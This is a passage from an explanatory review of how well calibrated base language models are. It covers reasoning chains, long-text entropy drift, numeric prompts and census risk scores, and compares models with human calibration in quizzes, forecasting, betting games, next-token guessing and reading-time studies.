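More recent work broadly supports the claim that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU and found the base models better calibrated, although less accurate. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) review the literature and describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on such tasks.

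They also checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found no calibration figures. These releases were examples rather than a complete survey. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include a calibration chart for the base model. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from models that outsiders can download, and it is uncertain whether the base models behind the most capable current systems behave the same way.

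Researchers have begun using base models' calibration to assess post-trained models' confidence, with conflicting results. *BaseCal* (2026) proposes correcting a post-trained model's confidence with signals from its base model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested base-model probabilities as a measure of confidence in answers written by post-trained Qwen3 models. These probabilities performed worse than counting how often the post-trained model's own samples agreed, for every model and dataset compared, with or without the reasoning that led to the answer.

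This doesn't contradict the measurements on direct answers, because the base model was scoring text that another model had written. Its probability for that text depends on wording and style as well as on whether the answer is right, much as in the early tests on T5. In the experiments with open questions, the confidence came from the base model's own answers, grouped by meaning. Good calibration in those experiments doesn't imply that a base model's probabilities reliably measure whether any given text is true.

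## Where base models are miscalibrated

Base models are mostly well calibrated when they answer short questions directly, but researchers have found several tasks on which they are not. These failures can have different causes. The model may have missed a way of lowering its loss that was hard to learn, which would make it an imperfect predictor. It may be reproducing a habit of human writers, which would support calling it an imitator. The test may also compare the model with something other than the text it learned to predict, such as the true odds of an event, in which case the failure is weak evidence about whether the model predicts or imitates.

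### Reasoning before answering

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered straight away, but underconfident on the same problems when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought). On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 answers to a problem was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was well below 100%.

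Suppose a model can work through a problem in many ways, and about 60% of them lead to the right answer. The rest go wrong at different points and end in different numbers, so among 50 attempts the right answer will nearly always be the most common one. If the model behaves like this on every problem, its confidence in its most common answer is about 60% and its accuracy is close to 100%, so it is underconfident by almost 40 points.

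The model's loss could then be lower. If the text gives the right answer, assigning it a probability of 0.6 adds 0.51 nats to the loss, nearly all of it avoidable. To avoid it, the model would have to favour, from the first word, solutions that end in its most common answer. But a model writing a single solution has no access to its other attempts, which are the evidence for which answer is most common. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a multi-step problem in advance, so Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that chain of thought could break calibration. They point out that reasoning improves answers for the same reason, since it lets the model do more computation than it could before its first word.

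The crowd imitator, which gives each answer the share of people who would give it, is underconfident in the same way when people make independent errors. In both cases the most common answer is much more reliable than its share suggests. But the crowd imitator's 70% reflects disagreement among people, not among one model's attempts as the 60% does here.

The disagreement is probably not copied from people. Most published solutions to such problems are correct, so a model that reproduced how often writers reach each answer would give the right one a probability near 100%. The results on trivia also fit this explanation. No combination of model type and answer style was mainly underconfident on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, even with reasoning. Reasoning seldom supplies a fact the model lacks, so its attempts have less chance to correct one another. A more direct test would compare the models' wrong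 answers with those of students, because a model that copied human mistakes should make the common ones about as often as students do.

When the most common answer is right, its share of the attempts is the proportion of attempts that are right. A share of 60% is therefore an accurate measure of how far to trust a single solution, and it is too low only as a measure of confidence in the most common answer.

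### Long text

A model can also be miscalibrated about text in general, even where there are no right or wrong answers. A model is entropy-calibrated if its log loss on human text equals the entropy of the text it generates. If the entropy is higher, the model is less certain of its own continuations than its success on human text warrants, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* calls it underconfident. Its text tends to become incoherent, while text with too little entropy becomes repetitive.

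Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the first measurements, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of plausible next words. The LSTMs in the table are an older kind of network, and the transformer is the kind used in current language models.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
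|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Word | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Word | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the difference is 0.95 nats per word, and it built up as the generated text grew longer.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* repeated the measurement in 2025 on base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with roughly half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem from its first 128 tokens. The samples were at most 1,024 tokens long, with 5,000 examples of each type of text. The log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, while the entropy of the models' continuations kept rising.

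Larger models did little better on prose. The paper fits a power law in which error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent of around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model with a hundred times as many parameters would have about 21% less error on prose and 75% less on code. Newer model families improved somewhat faster than older ones, which the paper tentatively attributes to changes in their training data.

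#### Why good next-token prediction does not prevent the drift

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that somebody wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from text that is increasingly its own. If it produces a slightly odd word, it must then continue a passage unlike those it learned from, which makes another odd word more likely. Log loss on human text does not measure this effect, because the calculation includes none of the model's own words.

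Braverman and colleagues worked out how bad the effect could be. Let *ε* be the model's average excess loss per word, compared with a perfect model of the text. Let *T* be the length of the text and *M* the size of the vocabulary. For a slightly smoothed version of the model,

|log loss − entropy per word| ≤ √(2*ε*(*T* + 1)) × (ln *M* + ln(1/*ε*)/*T*).

For a text of 1,000 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per word, the formula allows a gap of about 48 nats. No distribution over 50,000 words has an entropy above 10.8 nats, so this bound rules nothing out. The excess loss would have to fall below about 0.0005 nats per word for the bound to be useful. The paper also shows that the worst-case bound can't be improved in general, so a low loss on single words is compatible with a large mismatch in long texts.

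The bound shows that drift is possible, but not why increasing model size helps so little. To explain this, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* uses a deliberately simple model of generation. The generator samples words in proportion to how often they appeared in training. Once it produces a word that appeared only once, it samples all later words from a much more random distribution. The chance of this switch at each step is therefore the share of the training text made up of words that appeared exactly once, the same kind of singleton statistic that Kalai and colleagues used for birthdays.

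The chance of derailing falls faster with more data when rare words make up less of the text. Suppose the *n*th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*^α. With *m* training examples, the chance of derailing is then proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1). In prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance falls slowly, because more data keeps bringing in new rare words. In the code dataset α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. These predictions are close to the measured rates, though three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

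#### What the drift is evidence of

The drift is unlikely to be a human habit, because the human versions of the same passages did not become harder to predict. The choice of target can't explain it either, since both averages concern text and don't depend on facts.

The remaining explanation is that training did not fully minimise the loss. Braverman and colleagues proved that sharpening the distribution over whole texts by the right amount removes the mismatch and lowers the log loss. Computing this exactly would require summing over every possible text, so in practice people lower the sampling temperature instead, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that this reduced the entropy but raised the log loss.

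So only the hard adjustment would reduce the loss further, as we would expect from local loss optimality. The paper also proves that a model could correct its entropy without raising its loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each possible next token. The proof's procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so nobody could use it in practice. As with chain of thought, the obstacle is that the model would have to predict where its own text is going.

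Calibration tests cannot distinguish an ideal predictor from a perfect sampler of the writing population. Both would have equal entropy and log loss at every length. Because of the drift, a real base model behaves like either one only over short stretches.

### Chances stated in the prompt

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' probabilities follow odds stated in the prompt. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour. They argue that a calibrated model should give red a probability of about 50.2%. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, gave it 99.7%.

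The study used three sets of prompts: draws of coloured objects, short word problems with the same structure, and requests for a number drawn evenly from a stated range. It tested base and post-trained versions of eight openly available models, and four post-trained models from OpenAI. The score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the stated odds, with zero as a perfect match.

On the coloured objects, the post-trained models scored between 0.30 and 0.55. A fixed rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour scored 0.15, better than every model. The models' errors followed several patterns:

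- Some models favoured an option because of its position. GPT-4o-mini often chose the first colour mentioned and Llama 3.1 8B the second, whatever the numbers were.
- The words themselves mattered. When "white" came first, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more numerous colour, and when "white" came second, it tended to choose the other colour. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, it gave purple 99.8%, although the right figure was 34%.
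- Nearly all of the post-trained models put too much probability on one option.

The post-trained models showed these preferences. The base models are harder to assess on the same prompts because they assigned only 30–54% of their probability to the two colours and the rest to other continuations. A distance computed from these figures mostly measures how much probability went to those other continuations.

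The number-drawing prompts give a clearer view of base models, which put 82–96% of their probability on the available options. All eight base models scored better than their post-trained versions, with distances of 0.13–0.21 compared with 0.22–0.71. Lovering and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to low probability on the options, but the options received too much probability here for that to explain much. The most probable number should have received 23% on average, but base models gave it 28% and post-trained models gave it 66%. The base models therefore spread their probability about as widely as they should have, though they still favoured some numbers over others.

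It is less clear that a good predictor of text should follow the stated odds, which Lovering and colleagues present as a normative assumption. People who continue the marble story make up the colour and have no reason to choose blue in 98 cases out of 197. If 70% of writers named the last colour mentioned (an invented figure), a model that gave that colour a probability of 70% would be perfectly text-calibrated but would fail this test. To find out whether base models predict these texts badly, researchers would have to collect many human continuations and compare them with the models' probabilities.

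However, human habits cannot account for all the preferences. GPT-4o-mini leans towards the first option and Llama 3.1 8B towards the second, so they can't both be matching what people write after the same prompts. A side experiment by Lovering and colleagues found that people are poor at choosing randomly. Ten volunteers played a coin-guessing game in which the best strategy was to choose heads or tails at random. Only 7% of their sequences passed a statistical test of randomness, compared with 19–43% for three GPT models and 98% for a computer's random number generator. A model that copied human players would therefore fail the test too, but the GPT models' failures don't show that they copied people.

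The most consistent pattern in base models involved how common the numbers are in ordinary text, which Lovering and colleagues estimated from a public corpus of three trillion tokens. On the coloured objects, a base model's probabilities were further from the stated odds when one number in the prompt was much more common than the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71). This suggests that word frequencies interfere with the use of quantities, which would be a shortcoming in prediction. But small numbers are also the common ones, so a large difference in frequency may often go with lopsided odds. A model that always stayed near 50% would be furthest off when the odds are lopsided, so it could show the same correlation.

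### Outcomes that no text settles

A better-informed model could answer an exam question with certainty. But even the best possible predictor has to give many intermediate probabilities when predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, because people with the same age, education and occupation have different incomes. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a test with this kind of uncertainty from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau records the circumstances of millions of residents.

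The experimenters tested eight base models and nine post-trained ones on questions about 160,000 people. Each prompt identified the person as a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents, listed ten facts about them, and asked whether their income was (A) below or (B) above $50,000. The experimenters recorded the model's probabilities for the two letters, repeated the question with the options in the other order, and averaged the results. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical model, on 1.5 million other survey records.

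The AUC in the table measures how well the scores rank people with higher incomes above people with lower ones, regardless of calibration. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUC, base | AUC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
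| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

XGBoost had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.90 using the same ten facts, so those facts were enough to produce calibrated probabilities. The base models had calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.25, several times larger than those on mathematics questions answered directly, although the errors were calculated somewhat differently. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated.

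Base and post-trained models generally erred in opposite directions. The base models' scores clustered around 50%, which Cruz and colleagues describe as overestimating the uncertainty, while the post-trained models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average and the post-trained version was overconfident by 22, though both ranked people equally well. Post-training also generally worsened calibration on lettered questions in the four other census tasks, which included employment and moving house.

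Underconfidence accounts for only part of the base models' error. The base version of Llama 3 8B ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its more probable answer was right for only 38% of them. A model that answered "above" for everyone would have been right for about 37%. Llama 3 8B's scores were apparently too high overall, with most people above 50%, though they were somewhat higher for those who did earn more.

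Recentring and stretching the scores would be an easy adjustment, so local loss optimality seems to predict that the model would already have made it. But the theory applies to kinds of text on which training lowered the loss. Individual survey records written as lettered questions are presumably rare on the internet, so handling them badly would have added almost nothing to the model's pretraining loss. The prompts also contained no solved examples. In tests by Kadavath and colleagues, such examples largely corrected a base model that put the probability of its own answers being correct at about 50%. Adding solved census questions to the prompt would test whether the lack of examples also explains the miscalibration here.

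The format of the question also affects the direction of the error. When Cruz and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a letter, the base models as a group became overconfident. Calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 for the base version of Mixtral 8x7B but rose from 0.20 to 0.36 for that of Mistral 7B. If base models had a settled and accurate estimate of how often such people earn more than $50,000, the format should not have mattered this much.

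Imitation of people explains these results poorly. A model that copied people's confident guesses based on stereotypes should give extreme scores, but the base models gave cautious scores on the lettered questions. Some models treated racial groups differently. The two worst cases were post-trained models, which scored Black respondents 13 and 17 points lower than Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. Some base models scored Black respondents higher instead, so the results do not show that every model learned the same prejudice from human text.

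The tests of numeric prompts and census outcomes both date from 2024, and newer base models may do better on them. Base models are well calibrated on quizzes, where a model's uncertainty comes from what it has failed to learn. Those tested on the census questions were poorly calibrated, at least without examples to follow, and much of the uncertainty there lies in the outcomes themselves. For models of that time, good calibration on quizzes is therefore not evidence of good calibration on uncertain outcomes.

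## How well calibrated people are, including at predicting the next word

The inference from calibration also depends on people being worse calibrated than base models. Most of the evidence for this comes from general-knowledge quizzes, in which people are usually overconfident. But the people in these studies had little practice at giving probabilities, while a base model learns from the outcome of every prediction it makes in training. In other experiments, people predict text, which is closer to the model's task.

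### Confidence in quiz answers

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions* describes a typical experiment. People say whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, then give the probability that their answer is right. With two options, sensible probabilities run from 50% to 100%. The experimenter groups the answers by stated probability and compares that probability with the share of answers in the group that are right, just as one would for a language model.

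Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the research up to 1980. People were overconfident on most tasks, and more so on harder ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. On very easy questions, people were often underconfident. The errors were largest when people estimated quantities, such as a population or a distance. Experimenters asked them for a low figure and a high figure, with a 1% chance that the truth lay beyond each. The truth should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but Lichtenstein and colleagues report that it did so 20–50% of the time.

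*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers had called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people, and overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. The first two can go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and the reverse is true on easy tasks.

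Moore and Healy explain this by saying that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. As an invented example, suppose someone expects a score of 5 out of 10 on any quiz. After a hard quiz on which everyone scores 2, they might guess 3 for themselves and 4 for others. After an easy quiz on which everyone scores 9, they might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for others. A forecaster without any vanity who can't tell how hard a quiz is will still be overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on easy ones, even if their confidence is right on average.

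A calibration test does not compare one forecaster with another, so overplacement is irrelevant to the calibration of language models. If a base model copied people's confidence, however, the hard-easy effect should make it overconfident on hard questions. The largest models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on LogiQA, although its problems were difficult for them. This is evidence that the models did not copy people's confidence, but it is not decisive, because the researchers did not measure people's confidence on the same problems.

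### The choice of questions

In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that part of the overconfidence came from how experimenters chose their questions. To judge which of two cities is larger, people often use a clue, such as whether one of them has a famous football team. If the clue is right for 80% of all pairs of cities, and people who use it say they are 80% sure, they are perfectly calibrated for cities in general. But if an experimenter prefers pairs with surprising answers, the clue might be right for only 60% of the pairs in the quiz, and the same people would look overconfident by 20 percentage points. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues used pairs of German cities drawn at random, the overconfidence largely disappeared.

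This also explains some of the hard-easy effect, because a quiz with many misleading questions is hard. The explanation is less convincing for estimates of quantities, where people's ranges miss the truth up to half the time. The experimenters would have had to choose very unusual quantities to produce that many misses.

Researchers also select the questions they give to language models. Nearly all the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated even on SimpleQA, whose makers chose questions for their difficulty. But each prompt included five solved questions, which could have given the model information about the kind of quiz it was. People in the classic experiments generally had no such help. Some of the difference in calibration between people and models may therefore come from how researchers tested them.

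### Forecasters who get feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe them as "quite well calibrated" and note that they typically have several years of experience assessing probabilities. Much of the evidence comes from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who studied American forecasters' predictions of rain and temperature. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year. Meteorologists also score forecasts with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

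Besides long experience, the forecasters have good data and do the same task every day, which may also help explain their calibration. Training experiments partly separate these explanations. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, each followed by detailed feedback. Calibration improved considerably, mostly after the first session's feedback, and a second experiment with three sessions gave similar results. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks even before training.

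Feedback also matters for a theoretical reason. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another. If the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, they should always expect to be calibrated. Without such feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

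For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for each of 100 neighbouring towns on the same day. It will probably rain in nearly all of them or in almost none, so the forecaster will appear badly calibrated even if 70% was a sensible estimate. If the forecaster heard the result from each town before making the next forecast, their forecasts would quickly move towards 0% or 100%. Quiz questions can depend on one another too, for instance if one mistaken belief affects several answers. Kadane and Lichtenstein nevertheless suspected that the earlier findings of widespread overconfidence were sound.

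Pretraining is more like the forecasters' situation than the quiz-takers', because the model gets feedback on every token, and current models train on trillions of tokens. So at least part of the difference between calibrated models and overconfident people is that only the models got feedback.

Since people can become well calibrated, calibration in a model isn't evidence that it works in an unhuman way. It is still evidence that scored prediction shaped the model's probabilities, because scored prediction is also the best explanation of the weather forecasters' calibration. Both people and models can be well calibrated on some tasks but not others. People's training carried over to only some new tasks, and base models that are calibrated on quizzes were poorly calibrated on the census questions.

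### Betting on the next letter

In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon asked people to guess a passage letter by letter and counted the guesses they needed. From these counts, he estimated that the entropy of English lies between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). But the number of guesses doesn't directly measure a person's confidence. Someone who guesses "e" first may be nearly certain of it or may only slightly prefer it to "a".

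In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) replaced the guesses with bets. At each step, the player divided all their capital among 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. They received 27 times the amount they had bet on the correct symbol and lost the rest.

This game measures log loss. If a player puts a fraction *b* of their capital on the symbol that comes next, their capital is multiplied by 27*b*. After *n* symbols, a player who started with one unit has a capital *S* that satisfies

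log₂ 27 − (1/*n*) log₂ *S* = average of −log₂ *b*.

The right-hand side is the player's log loss in bits per symbol if we treat the bets as probabilities. Someone who spreads their money evenly keeps the same capital and has a loss of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Someone who puts half their money on the correct symbol multiplies their capital by 13.5 and has a loss of 1 bit. A player who bets everything on the wrong symbol loses it all, just as a model's loss is infinite if it gives the actual next token a probability of zero. Players' capital grows fastest in the long run if they bet in proportion to their true probabilities, so the game rewards calibration in the same way as pretraining.

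Teahan and Cleary report that individual players scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, while pooling their bets gave 1.25, better than any individual player. A loss of 1.25 bits per character means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct characters was about 42%.

For example, suppose one player bets 80% on the correct symbol for one letter and 20% for the next, while a second player does the reverse. Each loses 0.32 bits on one letter and 2.32 bits on the other, an average of 1.32. Averaging their bets puts 50% on the correct symbol both times, which loses only 1 bit per letter. This helps because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and the players make their mistakes on different letters. As with the chess models, a system can therefore outperform every individual by combining what individuals know.

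### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) directly compared people with language models at predicting web text one token at a time. In the first experiment, 60 participants made 18,530 guesses and saw the correct token after each one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. The smallest model tested, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant.

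A few hours of practice did not help much, even with immediate feedback. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours and were right 26–32% of the time, still less often than small models. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliarity with tokens may have been part of the problem.

#### How the researchers obtained people's probabilities

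Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, so the second experiment measured probabilities. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants compared two tokens at a time. They saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token. One was the actual next token, and GPT-2 small had generated the other. Participants then rated how likely the first candidate was to be the actual one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%.

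These comparisons can be turned into a probability for the actual token. Suppose the actual word is "coffee", the only other options are "tea" and "water", and a person thinks "tea" is half as likely as "coffee" and "water" a tenth as likely. Their probability for "coffee" is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 62.5%. With 50,000 possible tokens, asking about each one is impractical, so Shlegeris and colleagues used about ten alternatives per text, sampled from GPT-2 small, and corrected for how likely GPT-2 small was to produce each of them.

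Because GPT-2 generated the alternative words, a participant who thought its choices were indistinguishable from real text would sensibly answer 50% every time, whatever they thought of the two words. The researchers therefore weighted the score, a version of log loss, so that participants would do best by reporting how likely they thought one word was relative to the other. They acknowledge that some participants found the scoring hard to understand and that it is questionable to assume that participants played optimally.

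#### What overconfidence does to the estimate

The method is very sensitive to poor calibration. Suppose a person compares the actual token with ten alternatives, all of which GPT-2 small considers as likely as the actual one. The person prefers the actual token nine times and the alternative once. If they say 90% each time, the average ratio of the alternative's probability to the actual token's is

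(9 × 1/9 + 1 × 9) ÷ 10 = 1,

so the estimate gives them the same loss as GPT-2 small. If they say 99% each time, the average is

(9 × 1/99 + 1 × 99) ÷ 10 = 9.9,

which adds 3.3 bits to their loss on that token. Their preferences are the same in both cases, and only their confidence has changed.

People's estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's. The gap was much larger than the method's error, which was up to half a bit when Shlegeris and colleagues tested it on models. The method's main known bias makes every predictor's loss look lower than it is, so it doesn't explain people's high loss. Shlegeris and colleagues think this high loss probably comes partly from poor calibration and only partly from poor knowledge of what comes next.

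The researchers also rounded answers more coarsely, for example from 99% to 90%. This raised the models' loss significantly but hardly changed people's, which suggests that people's extreme answers contained little useful information beyond their moderate ones. The researchers didn't report a reliability diagram for people, however, so the study doesn't show how overconfident people were at each level of confidence. It also covered only 120 positions in the text.

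*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects that the comparison may be confounded by how much general knowledge language models can store. That matters for judging whether people or models reason better about text, but it shouldn't matter for calibration, because someone who knows less can stay calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities.

Shlegeris and colleagues also explain why people can write better than GPT-2 but predict the next word worse. A writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. People can therefore write well without assigning accurate probabilities, and we would have no reason to expect a model that reproduced only what people do when they write one text to be calibrated across the possible continuations.

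### Completing a sentence

Instead of asking people for probabilities, psychologists often ask many people to complete the same sentence and count how many choose each word. This is the cloze task. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, compared people's completions with actual text. They selected 300 four-word sentence beginnings from a collection of one trillion words of web text and asked 134 students to continue them. Here are some of the results:

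| Beginning | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key… | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of… | coffee | 40% | 28% |
| | tea | 39% | 61% |
| In the winter and… | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4% | 32% |
| | fall | 2% | 19% |
| It usually takes the… | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| | cake | none found | 8% |

The two sets of shares were only moderately correlated, at 0.52 for web text and 0.59 for a collection of books (on a logarithmic scale). Students preferred familiar words and words associated with those they had just read, which would explain why so many wrote "fall" after "winter".

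Their answers were also more spread out than real text. In the statistical model that Smith and Levy fitted, the students' shares were proportional to the shares in the text raised to the power 0.79, apart from preferences for particular kinds of words. A power below one flattens a distribution, and 0.79 is equivalent to a sampling temperature of about 1.27. The flattening was stronger when one continuation dominated in the text.

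If we treat the students' shares as probabilities, they are therefore poorly calibrated to the text and tend to be underconfident about its most common continuations. A base model that copied these shares would give "role" a probability of 42% and have a loss of 0.87 nats whenever "role" came next. If it gave "role" 94%, that loss would be 0.06 nats. So training on log loss should pull a model away from people's completions wherever they differ from the text.

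Some of the difference may come from the instructions, however, because the students were asked to type a natural continuation of the sentence rather than predict web pages. Smith and Levy tested this with reading times, because people read expected words faster. Another 38 students read sentences that began with the same phrases, and their reading times followed the first group's completions more closely than the frequencies in the text, so some of the bias seems to be in what readers expect. For the books, the effect was no longer significant after Smith and Levy allowed for other properties of the words, and they present the conclusion as provisional.

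Completions are also a coarse measure of what people expect. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) found that probabilities from GPT-2 small predicted reading times better than completions did on four of six measures, and completions were not better on any. With 40 to 90 responses per sentence, the completion task can't distinguish a word that people consider slightly unlikely from one they consider nearly impossible. GPT-2's advantage shrank when Nair and Oh estimated its probabilities from equally small samples of words it generated. Readers' expectations are therefore probably more finely graded than their completions suggest.

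### Larger models and reading times

If reading times reveal what people expect, they can also show which models' predictions are most similar to people's. Researchers calculate a model's surprisal, which is its log loss on a single word, usually in bits. They then check how much surprisal improves a statistical prediction of reading times that already accounts for factors like word length.

Earlier studies had found that better language models matched human reading behavior more closely. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets of texts, the match got worse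 with each increase in model size.

The larger models mostly went wrong on names, other nouns and adjectives, which they predicted much better than people did. For example, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability after "Elvis". On the groups of words responsible for most of the effect, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, which corresponds to a probability over four times as high. Oh and Schuler suggest that the larger models remember more of their training text.

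*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that most models' predictions match people's best early in training, at around two billion tokens, and then diverge from them. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) cites work that found the same effect in models trained on text without the test passages, which rules out their presence in the training text as the cause.

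#### Three explanations of the mismatch

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the mismatch to memory. A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. A large model is therefore more likely than most readers to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It can also recall a word from thousands of words earlier, which a reader may have forgotten. The paper adds that log loss encourages sharp predictions because it rewards only the exact word. In contrast, a reader who doesn't know Elvis's birthplace expects the name of some city.

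*Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) reports that flattening the models' probabilities with a temperature of about 2.5 improved their match to English reading times, and that flattening helped for all four models and all three collections of text. This is consistent with the flatter distributions that Smith and Levy found in people's completions, although the two temperatures measure different things.

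*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes a second explanation, that reading times depend mainly on simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, which leaves little time to work out the full meaning of the context. The probabilities from Pythia models predicted reading times best at about the point in training when they most resembled these simple statistics. If this explanation is right, reading times reflect people's quick expectations and provide little evidence of the predictions they would make with time to think.

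The third explanation concerns which part of a model researchers examine. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and experimenters can convert the state of an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) did this for 21 models and found that the intermediate layers of large models matched human data at least as well as small models did. On one set of stories, the earliest fifth of the layers improved the prediction of reading times about three times as much as the last fifth. The last layers were much better at predicting how long people took, on the same stories, to choose between two possible next words, which is a slower task.

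A large model may therefore form something like a reader's quick expectations before it reaches a sharper prediction. The match with reading times can't prove this, because different computations can produce similar surprisals. But given that match, poor agreement at the final layer doesn't show that the whole model works unlike a reader.

Reading times are also indirect evidence about calibration, because the statistical analysis estimates from the data how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, so doubling every surprisal would fit the data equally well. The studies show that the words readers find surprising differ from the ones large models give low probabilities, but they don't measure how wrong readers' probabilities are.

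### Readers and writers

These experiments make it very unlikely that a base model's probabilities are copies of one reader's expectations. Even small models predict web text better than individuals do, and further training makes the probabilities of large models less like readers' expectations. The idea that models copy a group of readers doesn't fit the evidence well either. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study in which 50 people together predicted 28% of the next words in a podcast, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

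The population sampler, which reproduces how often writers continue a text in each way, does fit, because it copies writers, who did not have to guess the next word, rather than readers, who did. Among writers who begin a sentence with "He played a key", 94% continue with "role", but only 42% of the students chose that word. A system that reproduces the writers' frequency predicts far better than the students. We should therefore expect a perfect imitation of how people write to predict text better than people can.

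Comparing people and models could still test whether a model copies people's confidence. The most informative test would give people and base models the same questions and the same solved examples. Half the questions would be chosen at random and half chosen to be misleading, and people would place bets instead of stating percentages. A model that copied people's confidence should be overconfident on the same questions as they are. If the model's uncertainty instead reflected its own knowledge, its confidence should depend on how often it answers correctly, including on questions that people find easy but the model often gets wrong.

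## Confidence that a model states in words or numbers

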